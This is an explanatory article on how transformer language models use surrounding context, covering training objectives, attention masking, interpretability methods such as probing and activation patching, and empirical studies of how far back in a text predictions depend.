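# How language models use surrounding context

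## What does it mean for a language model to condition on context?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The early bird catches the", it computes a probability for every possible next word, high for "worm" and very low for "piano". After "The removal men carried the", "piano" becomes more likely than "worm", although nothing inside the program has changed. Researchers call this dependence of the prediction on the surrounding text conditioning on context. Chat assistants and translation systems write by predicting a piece of text, appending it, and predicting again. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for machine translation.

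### Tokens and conditional probability

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, explain why with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." It has 36 units if it is split into characters, and character sequences soon become very long. Splitting it into words gives only seven units, but a vocabulary of whole words has to be enormous and still can't represent words outside it. Current models give common words their own tokens, break rarer words into segments such as "pre" or "cious", and keep single characters so that any word can be spelled out. A distance of 200 tokens is therefore usually somewhat less than 200 words.

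Write a text as tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The expression $P(x_t \mid c)$ stands for the probability of token $x_t$ given a context $c$. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole text is a product of such terms:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The rule is exact for any distribution over texts. The model estimates the factors using learned numbers called its parameters, $\theta$. The smaller version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 110 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed while the model processes a new text, so that text can affect a prediction only through $c$. A model uses some part of the context if changing that part changes the distribution $P_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$.

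### Two training objectives

A left-to-right model, such as those of OpenAI's GPT series, learns to predict each token from its left context, the tokens before it. Training looks for the parameters that maximise

$$\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

summed over all the texts in the training set. Every position supplies one prediction, and the right context, the tokens after the one in question, is off limits at each of them.

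Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained a masked model instead. Their procedure hides some tokens and asks the network to restore them from the text on both sides. If $A$ is the set of hidden positions and $\bar{x}$ the text with those positions blanked out, the objective is to maximise

$$\sum_{i\in A}\log P_\theta(x_i\mid \bar{x})$$

In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) hide "early" and "worm" in a proverb, leaving "The ___ bird catches the ___". To restore "early", the model can use "The" on the left and "bird catches the" on the right, but not "worm", which would have been the best clue. Xiao and Zhu count this as a weakness of the method because hidden tokens often depend on one another, while the objective treats each prediction separately.

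A masked model has to hide the words it predicts because a transformer has many layers. If every word were visible and the model could use context from both sides, a word's neighbour could take in information about the word in one layer and pass it back in the next, making the prediction trivial. BERT's training procedure selects 15% of tokens for prediction. It replaces 80% of those with a placeholder, swaps 10% for a random token and leaves 10% unchanged, because the placeholder never appears once the model is in use. A masked model therefore gets a training signal from about one token in seven, while a left-to-right model gets one from every token. But the masked model can also use the context to the right, which often resolves what the left context leaves ambiguous.

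The training objectives also determine what a researcher can measure. A left-to-right model gives the probability of each word given the words before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the sentence. A masked model gives the probability of a word at a chosen position. For example, *What BERT is not* (2019), a set of psycholinguistic tests, replaces the word of interest with a mask token and converts the model's scores at that position into probabilities. Multiplying such probabilities across a sentence gives a usable score, but not the sentence's probability, because each one is conditioned on the other words in the sentence.

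### Log loss and perplexity

Both objectives are equivalent to minimising log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, 1.39 for 0.25 and 4.61 for 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, the average is 1.39, and the perplexity is $e^{1.39}\approx 4$. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Small differences in loss look larger on this scale. For example, when loss falls from 3.0 to 2.9, perplexity falls from about 20.1 to 18.2. Because loss and perplexity are both averages per token, they can be compared directly only between models that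 split text into tokens in the same way.

Log loss also measures how much context improves a prediction. Suppose a model gives "worm" a probability of 0.02 when it has only the word "the", and 0.80 when it has the whole proverb. The extra words reduce the loss on this token from 3.91 to 0.22, a drop of 3.69. An average can hide such a gain. If one token in a hundred benefits this much and the other 99 not at all, mean loss falls by less than 0.04, and someone who looks only at the average might conclude that the extra context hardly matters.

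### Attention, its mask, and position

The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer), and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. One part of each layer processes each position separately, and another part, attention, gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions. In a pure transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so the context can affect a prediction only that way.

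The network multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. To find out how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, it computes the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. The value is the content that $j$ passes on. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, one row per position, the whole operation is

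$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The softmax function exponentiates each score in a row and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The number of entries in a query or key is $d_k$. Vectors with more entries produce larger dot products, and very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one position and slow learning, so Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

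$M$ is the mask. In a left-to-right model, the entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 when $j\le i$ and minus infinity when $j>i$. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so position $i$ gives no weight to later positions and can draw only on itself and earlier ones. In a masked model, $M$ is 0 everywhere, so attention is open in both directions. The term "masked" is confusing because it refers to hiding tokens in the input, which a left-to-right model doesn't do, rather than to blocking attention. Devlin and colleagues describe the smaller BERT and the first GPT model as nearly identical in architecture apart from GPT's blocking of attention to later positions.

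Suppose, for example, that the third position in a text has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for positions one, two and three after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. If the values were single numbers, say 10, 20 and 30, the third position would receive 0.787 × 10 + 0.107 × 20 + 0.107 × 30, or about 13.2. If a fourth token had a score of 5, it would receive 94% of the weight without a mask. The left-to-right mask sets its weight to 0, so the result stays at 13.2.

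Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer design used eight heads per layer. During training, some heads develop recognisable specialities.

The first position's weight of 79% does not mean that it was responsible for 79% of the outcome, because its contribution also depends on its value. If that value were 0, the position would contribute nothing. Beyond the first layer, each position's vector already includes information from other positions, so a weight on the first position is no longer a weight on the first token alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

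Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula so far depends on word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens leaves a weighted sum over them unchanged, which would make "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" hard to distinguish. Designers therefore add position information. The original transformer adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), learn a separate vector for each position, which limits the model to a maximum length. BLOOM, an openly released model, lowers each attention score by an amount that grows with distance. Most modern models have adopted rotary encoding. As *ConvPE* (2026) summarises it, the network rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the score reflects how far apart two tokens are.

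Some recent designs interleave layers that attend to the entire text with layers of other kinds, some of which cover only nearby tokens. The layers that attend to the entire text receive no explicit position information. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) presents evidence that the other layers provide enough information for them to recover relative position.

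### Four ways of finding out what a model uses

The attention mask determines which tokens can affect a prediction, but experiments are needed to find out which ones do, and how. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are" to agree with "keys", but a model that relied on the nearest noun, "cabinet", would favor "is".

The simplest experiment is input ablation, which means deleting, scrambling or replacing some of the words and recording how much the log loss rises. If removing "The keys to" lowers the probability of "are", the model's output depended on those words. This is causal evidence about the model as a whole, but it doesn't show where in the network the dependence lies. The altered text may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the added loss comes from the text being unusual rather than from the missing information; *Right Answer,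 Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes this problem for methods that disturb the input. An unchanged loss is only weak evidence that the model ignored the removed words, because when a text gives the same information twice, removing one copy may change nothing even though the model was using it.

Minimal pairs avoid much of the strangeness. The researcher compares two natural texts that differ in a single respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and checks whether the model's preference between "are" and "is" flips. If it does, the model is sensitive to that difference, but the pair cannot show which rule produced the flip. "Keys" is both the grammatical subject and the first noun, so a model that always matched the verb to the first noun would pass too. Distinguishing the two rules requires further pairs for which they predict different verbs.

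Probing examines a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for a given input. Researchers freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations. Here, a probe might take the vector $h$ at the word "cabinet" and predict whether the subject is plural, usually with $\hat{y}=\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work that extracted full parse trees from BERT's activations with good precision.

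A probe can detect information that the model never uses. For example, suppose a network's activation at some layer consists of two numbers, and later layers use only the first. The second is 1 when the subject of the sentence is plural and 0 otherwise. A probe on this layer would detect whether the subject is plural with perfect accuracy, yet setting the second number to 0 in every sentence would not change any output. As Barez and colleagues point out, real activations may well contain unused information like this, left over from earlier processing.

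A probe may also reach high accuracy because it learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones, the margin is only five points, so the 97% is poor evidence that the activations encode the property. Low accuracy is inconclusive too, since the activations may contain the information in a form too complicated for a simple probe to extract.

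To establish use, researchers have to intervene on the activations. The standard technique is activation patching. Run the model on the "keys" sentence and on the "key" sentence, then run the first again while overwriting some component, such as one layer's vector at one position or the output of one attention head, with its counterpart from the second run. The effect of component $S$ is

$$s_S = M(\text{original run})-M(\text{patched run})$$

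where $M$ is now a measure of the behaviour, for instance the score for "are" minus the score for "is" before the softmax. Suppose this difference is 3 for "keys" and −2 for "key", and patching one head takes the "keys" run from 3 down to −1. The effect is 4, out of a gap of 5, so the head carries much of what distinguishes the two sentences. Patching in the other direction, from "keys" into "key", tests whether the component is enough to bring "are" back.

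The result of a patching experiment depends on the pair of sentences used. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered prompt in effect defines the task. Replacing "keys" with "key" tests grammatical number, while replacing it with "letters", which is also plural, tests which noun occurred. Patching can also combine activations that would never occur together in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch may succeed by activating an otherwise dormant pathway, though Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is in practice.

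A variant called amnesic probing joins the last two methods. It takes the direction $w$ that a probe has found and removes it from the activation:

$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

If the model's predictions then get worse, the information along $w$ probably mattered, unless the removal also damaged something else. If they stay the same, the model may still have used the information but have a second copy elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that a successful patch does not prove that the component is the only cause, and a failed one does not prove that it is irrelevant. The textbook says that before anyone claims to have found a mechanism, patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and the effect should carry over to sentences that were not used to find it.

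## How much of the preceding text affects a prediction?

A left-to-right model can use all of the preceding text, up to the maximum length it accepts. Input ablation can show how much of that text affects its predictions. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, applied this method to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that transformers later displaced. An LSTM reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in vectors of fixed size, so information from a distant word must persist through hundreds of updates to influence a prediction.

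In one study, researchers trained one language model on Wall Street Journal articles and another on Wikipedia, then limited how many preceding tokens each received at test time. Beyond about 150 tokens of news text, or 250 tokens of Wikipedia, more context improved perplexity by only about 1%. Changing the size of the network didn't change how much context it used.

The researchers also scrambled the text instead of removing it. Shuffling the words inside a 20-token window hurt predictions much only if the window lay within the last 20 tokens, roughly one sentence. Shuffling or even reversing all the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss. Replacing those words with random text raised the loss, so the predictions depended on which distant words had occurred, but not on their order.

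The LSTM also seemed to copy words only from nearby text. When a word's only earlier occurrences were more than 50 tokens back, deleting them raised perplexity by 2%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%. The general subject of the distant text apparently mattered more than the particular word.

The LSTM was trained only on intact text, so some of the added loss may come from unfamiliar input. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds.

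### Usable information

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, dealt with this problem by training a new model for each kind of altered text. Their models were transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, trained from scratch on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The quantity they measured is usable information, which Xu and colleagues had defined a year earlier:

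$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{p_1\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_1(Y)\right]-\inf_{p_2\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_2(Y\mid X)\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the next token, $X$ is the context, and $\mathcal V$ is a family of models, such as all transformers of a given design. Each infimum is the lowest average loss that the family can approach. In practice, you train one model without $X$ and another with $X$, and subtract the second loss from the first.

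How much usable information a text contains depends on the family of models allowed to use it. For example, websites often store a password as a hash, a string computed from the password by a function that is very hard to reverse. The hash in principle narrows the password down to a few candidates, but it contains almost no usable information about the password because no efficient program can recover the password from it in practice.

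To find out what an alteration destroys, O'Connor and Andreas compare three losses:

$$A=\frac{L_{\text{altered}}-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.10 without some block of earlier text, 3.00 with the block intact, and 3.02 with the block scrambled. Scrambling removes 0.02 of the 0.10 reduction in loss, or 20% of the block's usable information.

In the experiments, the block was 512 tokens long, and intact text followed it. The mid-range condition covers predictions of the first 256 tokens after the block, and the long-range condition covers the next 256. The shares of usable information lost were:

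| Change to the 512-token block | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Reorder groups of three within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Reorder whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Reorder groups of three across the block | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Keep only nouns | 20% | below 0 |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
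| Replace the block with the 512 tokens before it | 55% | 69% |

Few changes caused a loss of less than 15%. In the mid-range condition, these were shuffling within groups of three (14%) and deleting everything except nouns and verbs (13%). In the long-range condition, they were reordering sentences (14%) and keeping only nouns or only content words (no loss). The paper's abstract gives "less than 15%" for both shuffling words within sentences and keeping only nouns, at both ranges. However, the detailed results include a 55% loss for shuffling words within sentences in the long-range condition and a 20% loss for keeping only nouns in the mid-range condition.

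A value below 0 means that the model trained on nouns alone predicted better than the one trained on the full text. Deleting words can't add information, but O'Connor and Andreas suspect that it limited overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training text that don't recur elsewhere. If so, the result reflects the modest training set as much as it reflects English, and a model trained on far more text might well predict worse without the verbs and function words.

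Word order affected these transformers' predictions at distances where it made no difference to the LSTM's. The last row of the table also suggests that distant text does more than indicate the topic, because the 512 tokens before the block usually have the same topic but were a poor substitute. However, the percentages in the long-range column are shares of a small gain. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4%, which is about 0.04 in log loss. Losing 84% of that gain raises log loss by a little over 0.03 per token.

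O'Connor and Andreas also repeated some of the tests the older way, altering the text only at test time. Deleting classes of words then worsened predictions far more than it had for models trained on text with those words deleted, which supports the worry about Khandelwal's method.

### The shortest context that is enough

An average over all tokens doesn't show how many of them need distant text. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, therefore looked at one prediction at a time. Their minimal context length is the smallest number of recent tokens from which a model predicts the next token correctly and with some confidence:

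$$\text{MCL}(s\mid t)=\min\left\{\ell:\ \text{top}(s_{-\ell})=t\ \text{ and }\ p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}\ge 0.2\right\}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the preceding text, $s_{-\ell}$ is its last $\ell$ tokens, and $t$ is the token that actually came next. Given $s_{-\ell}$, the model ranks the token $\text{top}(s_{-\ell})$ highest, and its two highest probabilities are $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$. For example, suppose the next word in a travel story is "Lisbon". Given the last 32 tokens, a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.30 and "Lisbon" 0.25. Given the last 96, which mention Portugal, it assigns "Lisbon" 0.60 and "Porto" 0.20. If those are the only lengths tried, the minimal context length is 96.

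Vakilian and colleagues used three openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B. The texts included news, Wikipedia and short fiction, cut to 1,000 tokens, as well as government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They took 10,000 positions from each collection. They shortened the context by blocking attention to the earlier tokens, which leaves the position information of the remaining tokens unchanged.

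The last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for 75–80% of the sampled predictions. The pattern was similar in eight languages and in computer code, mathematics and medical text.

But the sample contains only positions where the model predicted the right token with the required margin. If something on the first page raises the probability of a name from 0.01 to 0.30, but another word still ranks higher, the name has no minimal context length and the sample excludes it. The sample may well therefore include an unusually large share of tokens that are easy to guess from nearby words.

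The scale is also coarse. The shortest context tested was 32 tokens, so a word almost determined by the two words before it gets the same score as one that needs the whole preceding sentence. In the long documents, lengths increased in steps of 64, so "at most 96" covers only the two shortest contexts tested.

Vakilian and colleagues also applied a stricter test, asking how much context a model needs before its entire distribution over next tokens comes close to the one it produces with the full text. They measured closeness by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. For LLaMA-3 on government reports, 96 tokens were enough for 75% of predictions by the original criterion but only 36% by the stricter one. With 64 tokens, the shares were 81% and 45% on news, and 78% and 32% on Wikipedia. So nearby text is often enough to identify the most likely word, but text further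 back still changes the probabilities of the alternatives.

### Log loss at longer distances

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. They revisit the predictability of English, which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied in 1951 by having people guess the next character of a text. He took the results to suggest that predictability levels off after about 100 characters of context. Language models make it possible to extend his experiment to much longer contexts.

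Scheibner and colleagues measured log loss in bits, so a token's loss falls by one bit when its probability doubles. They tested OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model of their own. On long web pages, the loss of all four was still falling at the longest distances measured, about 10,000 characters for the three released models. At roughly 4.8 characters per token, that is about 2,100 tokens, over twenty times the 96 tokens that satisfied Vakilian's criterion. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four loss curves nearly coincide, although the models differ in size and training data.

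The results varied by genre. Loss on Wikipedia also fell throughout, though more slowly than on web pages. Loss on poetry was considerably higher and seemed to plateau. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether poems contain less long-range structure or whether the models had learned less about poetry than about web text.

For web pages, each measurement starts near the top of the page, so a token with 10,000 characters of context is also about 10,000 characters into its page. If the later parts of long web pages are more repetitive, that would also lower the loss. Two other pieces of evidence suggest that repetition isn't the whole explanation.

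Scheibner and colleagues also counted how often pairs of characters occur a given distance apart, without using a language model. On web pages, they found weak statistical dependence between characters thousands of positions apart. The dependence was weaker in Wikipedia and seemed to decline faster beyond about 1,000 characters, consistent with the slower fall in loss.

In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the same six books repeatedly, varying only the length of the context. They used three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, adapted for long inputs. For one of the models, Yi-6B-200K, mean log loss fell from 2.105 to 2.015 as the context grew from about 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Each doubling helped less than the one before, with the first lowering the loss by 0.027 and the last by 0.009.

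### How both results can hold

Minimal context length counts tokens, while log loss averages over them. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of tokens gain nothing from text more than 96 tokens back, and the remaining 20% gain 0.5 bit each. The mean loss then falls by

$$0.8\times 0+0.2\times 0.5=0.1\ \text{bit per token}$$

A gain of 0.5 bit multiplies a token's probability by about 1.41, for example from 0.20 to 0.28. Suppose four out of five predictions in a text need only short context. A model that reads further back still has a lower average loss because it predicts the rest better.

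At 4.8 characters per token, an improvement of 0.1 bit per token is about 0.02 bit per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), a theoretical paper that tries to explain the curves of Scheibner and colleagues, puts the noise in the measurements at long context lengths at about the same size. An improvement this small is therefore hard to see between two neighbouring context lengths and shows up only as a trend across many.

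The other 80% may also benefit from earlier text, because the search for the minimal context length stops once the correct token leads by 0.2 in probability. If a token has a probability of 0.60 given the last 32 tokens and 0.95 given the full text, its minimal context length can be 32, even though the earlier text reduces its loss by $\log_2(0.95/0.60)$, or 0.66 bit.

In real text, more context seems to improve predictions a lot for some tokens and slightly for many. Scheibner and colleagues computed the entropy of each prediction, which equals the expected log loss if the model's probabilities are right. As context increased, a growing group of tokens had entropy close to zero, so the model was almost certain what came next. The rest of the distribution moved slowly towards lower values. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average entropy.

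The slow shift may occur because a longer text gives more evidence about properties that all its parts share, such as subject and style. Scheibner and colleagues discuss a model of this kind, in which the words depend on a hidden variable that the reader estimates more and more precisely. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* makes a similar assumption, but the uncertainty is about the text's effective grammar rather than a hidden variable. If this is right, loss can fall over thousands of characters even if no particular distant word is important. This explanation is probably incomplete, because O'Connor and Andreas's models did so badly when earlier text from the same document replaced the right block.

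### Which tokens gain from distant text

In Khandelwal's LSTM, predictions of determiners such as "the" depended only on the last 10 tokens. Context beyond about 50 tokens did not improve predictions of words that were frequent in training, but more than 200 tokens helped with rarer words. Transformers show a similar division over much longer distances. Hu and colleagues found that doubling the context improved predictions of nouns and adjectives the most, and usually improved those of function words and punctuation the least.

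The first token of a word generally gained more than the later ones, as expected, because a model that has seen "Lis" can predict "bon" with little help from much earlier text. Vakilian and colleagues, however, found no meaningful difference between first and later tokens. This may be because they included only tokens the model already predicted correctly, which excludes many of the unpredictable first tokens that have the most to gain.

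The benefit of adding text is also related to repetition. Hu and colleagues counted how often the five-token phrase ending in the predicted token occurred in the newly added text, relative to the text the model already had. The more the added text increased the number of occurrences, the more the prediction tended to improve, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. For example, distant text should help a model predict a name or fixed expression that recurs throughout a book.

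It's harder to say how many tokens benefit from distant text. When Hu and colleagues doubled Yi's context from about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 52.6% of tokens became more probable and 43.7% became less probable. Between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, the figures were 39.8% and 35.4%. They conclude that a large share of tokens benefits, but the percentage that improved probably overstates how many tokens depend on distant text. Nearly as many became less probable, so much of the change may be small fluctuations in both directions.

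Hu and colleagues also suggest that overconfidence may account for part of the fall in loss. With longer input, the models' distributions became more concentrated even where the top prediction was wrong. Greater confidence can't explain the fall by itself, because log loss heavily penalises unjustified confidence. It lowers the average loss only if the model was underconfident before or the extra text improved its predictions. In Scheibner's measurements at long context lengths, entropy was close to loss for three of the four models, as expected if their confidence is justified. For Qwen3, entropy was lower than loss, which suggests some overconfidence.

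Tokens that answer a question about a long text are a special case, since the answer may occur only once, thousands of tokens back. Vakilian and colleagues compared each token's probability given the full story with its probability given only the last 32 tokens. The full story raised the probability by at least 0.05 to 0.07 for over half of the answer tokens and fewer than 5% of the others. When they further increased the probability of tokens with such a rise, Qwen2-7B's answers to questions about stories improved from 33.6 to 38.5 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference answers. Relevant information in the distant text had evidently affected the model's predictions, but too weakly. Vakilian and colleagues attribute this to training on text in which most tokens are predictable from their neighbours.

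### Why models learn long-range structure late

Scheibner and colleagues tracked the loss of their own 1.7-billion-parameter model during training. The loss soon came close to its final value at short context lengths but improved much more slowly at long ones.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation based on the amount of training text. A model can learn that tokens $n$ positions apart are related only if their correlation stands out from the accidental correlations in a finite sample. In natural text, the strength of the correlation falls with distance roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a constant that depends on the kind of text. In a training set of $P$ tokens, the accidental correlations have a size of about $P^{-1/2}$. Setting the two equal gives the greatest distance over which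 the model can learn to use context:

$$n^{*}(P)\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ were 1, for example, doubling this distance would take four times as much training text.

The benefit of reaching further back also shrinks. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the lowest achievable loss with $n$ tokens of context, $H_n$, approaches its limit $H_\infty$ as

$$H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. Each doubling of the context therefore removes about 20% of the remaining excess loss for the stories and about 17% for Wikipedia. Together, the two relations predict that excess loss falls with training data as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. This prediction matched the measured loss of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on the two collections. It assumes that a model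 quickly learns to make good use of text within its current range, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks.

Results from larger training runs are consistent with this, though the evidence is less direct. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss of individual tokens in more than 100 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed level, then dropped fairly quickly and levelled off again. This drop tended to come later for tokens that depend on longer stretches of preceding text.

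If the usable range grows with training data, the largest current models should benefit from text further back than the models in these experiments, which have at most about 8 billion parameters. Vakilian and colleagues found much the same distribution of minimal context lengths in Llama models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Scheibner's curves for a 1-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model nearly coincide at long distances. These comparisons give only slight guidance about models such as DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 80 times as large as any of those tested.

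## What does the text after a word add to the judgment of it?

In "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank was covered in reeds", the text up to and including "bank" is the same, and only the later words show whether the sentence is about money or a river. A left-to-right model therefore computes the same vector at "bank" in both sentences. The input vector depends only on the token and its position, which are the same in both. Each layer then computes a new vector at "bank" using only the previous vectors at "The" and "bank", which are also the same.

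A classifier that reads only this vector must give both sentences the same answer. If all the test sentences begin with "The bank", and half are about money and half about rivers, its accuracy can't exceed 50%, however large the model is. The model can still distinguish the two meanings, because the position of "reeds" can attend to "bank" and combine the two words, but it stores the result at "reeds" or later.

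This complicates comparisons between models. In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) describe software that measures how far apart a model places the vectors of one word used in different subject areas, such as "bank" in articles on banking and on rivers. They warn that a left-to-right model may score low because the word tends to come early in its sentence, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is less sensitive to context.

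A masked model avoids the problem because the vector at "bank" can include information from "rates" or "reeds" as early as the first layer. In use, the model can receive the whole sentence unmasked, so this vector can reflect both the word itself and the text on either side.

### Bidirectional context and bidirectional attention

Masked models differ from left-to-right models in having bidirectional context and bidirectional attention. With bidirectional context, a prediction can use text on both sides of the predicted token. With bidirectional attention, all the tokens in some block can attend to one another. Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) varied the two separately in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*.

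One method lets a prediction use text on both sides without letting the other words attend in both directions. It moves the hidden token to the end, so "The ___ was covered in reeds" becomes "The was covered in reeds ___", and the placeholder keeps the position information of the second word. With ordinary left-to-right attention, the placeholder can use the whole sentence, but "was" still can't use "reeds". A prefix model does the opposite. It lets tokens in the first part of a document attend in both directions, then predicts the rest from left to right, so its predictions never use text to the right of the predicted token.

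One rule covers all these attention patterns. Position $i$ can attend to position $j$ if

$$j\le\max(i,b)$$

where $b$ is the length of the open block. Setting $b$ to 0 gives a left-to-right model, and setting it to the length of the document opens attention everywhere.

Artetxe and colleagues trained 24 models of six designs, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. These are the results for the largest size:

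| Training | Next-token perplexity | Filling a one-word gap | Multiple choice | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only, left-to-right attention | 11.44 | 78.0% | 69.0% | 88.6% |
| Hidden tokens only, open attention | not tested | 78.7% | not tested | 91.0% |
| Both objectives, left-to-right attention | 12.03 | 77.9% | 67.8% | 88.8% |
| Both objectives, open block of varying length | 12.86 | 78.5% | 67.2% | 90.3% |

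In the gap-filling test, every model chose from the same 32 candidate words. The models answered the multiple-choice questions without further training. Fine-tuning means further training on labelled examples of a task. The last column averages six tasks in which the model classifies a sentence or a pair of sentences.

Bidirectional attention helped with both gap filling and fine-tuning. The clearest evidence comes from two smaller models, each with 355 million parameters, that learned only to restore hidden tokens. The model with bidirectional attention was more accurate, scoring 75.1% versus 73.4% on gap filling and 88.0% versus 85.2% after fine-tuning. Bidirectional context without bidirectional attention made almost no difference to fine-tuning (first and third rows of the table).

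Both additions made next-token prediction worse, and larger models didn't close the gap. Log loss differs by about 0.12 per token between the first and last rows, compared with 0.07 for the smallest models. The harm seems to come from the training rather than from open attention itself. When the model in the last row predicted the final fifth of a document, reading the first four fifths in both directions lowered its perplexity slightly, from 11.35 to 11.24. The plain left-to-right model did better, at 10.15. Artetxe and colleagues suggest that masking adds noise to the text, and that both masking and the open block leave fewer tokens for training next-token prediction.

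The left-to-right model did surprisingly well at filling gaps, given that no prediction it makes uses the right context. It tried each candidate word in the gap and computed the probability of the whole text. Bayes' rule explains why this works. For a candidate word $w$,

$$P(w\mid \text{left},\text{right})\propto P(w\mid\text{left})\;P(\text{right}\mid\text{left},w)$$

Suppose a model gives "table" a probability of 0.003 after "The", and "bank" 0.001. It then gives "was covered in reeds" a probability of one in a billion after "The table" and 20 in a billion after "The bank". Multiplying each word's probability by that of the text after it gives a ratio of 3 to 20. The later words have therefore made "bank" more likely than "table", with a probability of 87% if these are the only candidates.

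The drawback is that the model must run separately for each candidate. The vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, so Artetxe and colleagues used a small masked model to narrow this to 32 candidates, which included the right word in 95% of cases.

### Labelling words and names

Scoring candidates works for choosing a word to fill a gap, but in other tasks the word is known and the system has to classify it. In named entity recognition, for example, a system finds the names in a text and labels each as a person, place, organisation or something else. Usually, a classifier labels every token using the vector at that token. Researchers report the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's labelled names that are right with the share of the real names it found.

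In "Jones Medical completes acquisition", this method with GPT-2 labelled "Jones" as the beginning of a person's name and "Medical" as the continuation of an organisation's name. Goto, Nagao and Koreeda (2024) use this example in *Acquiring Bidirectionality via Large and Small Language Models* to show that names at the start of a sentence are especially difficult for left-to-right models.

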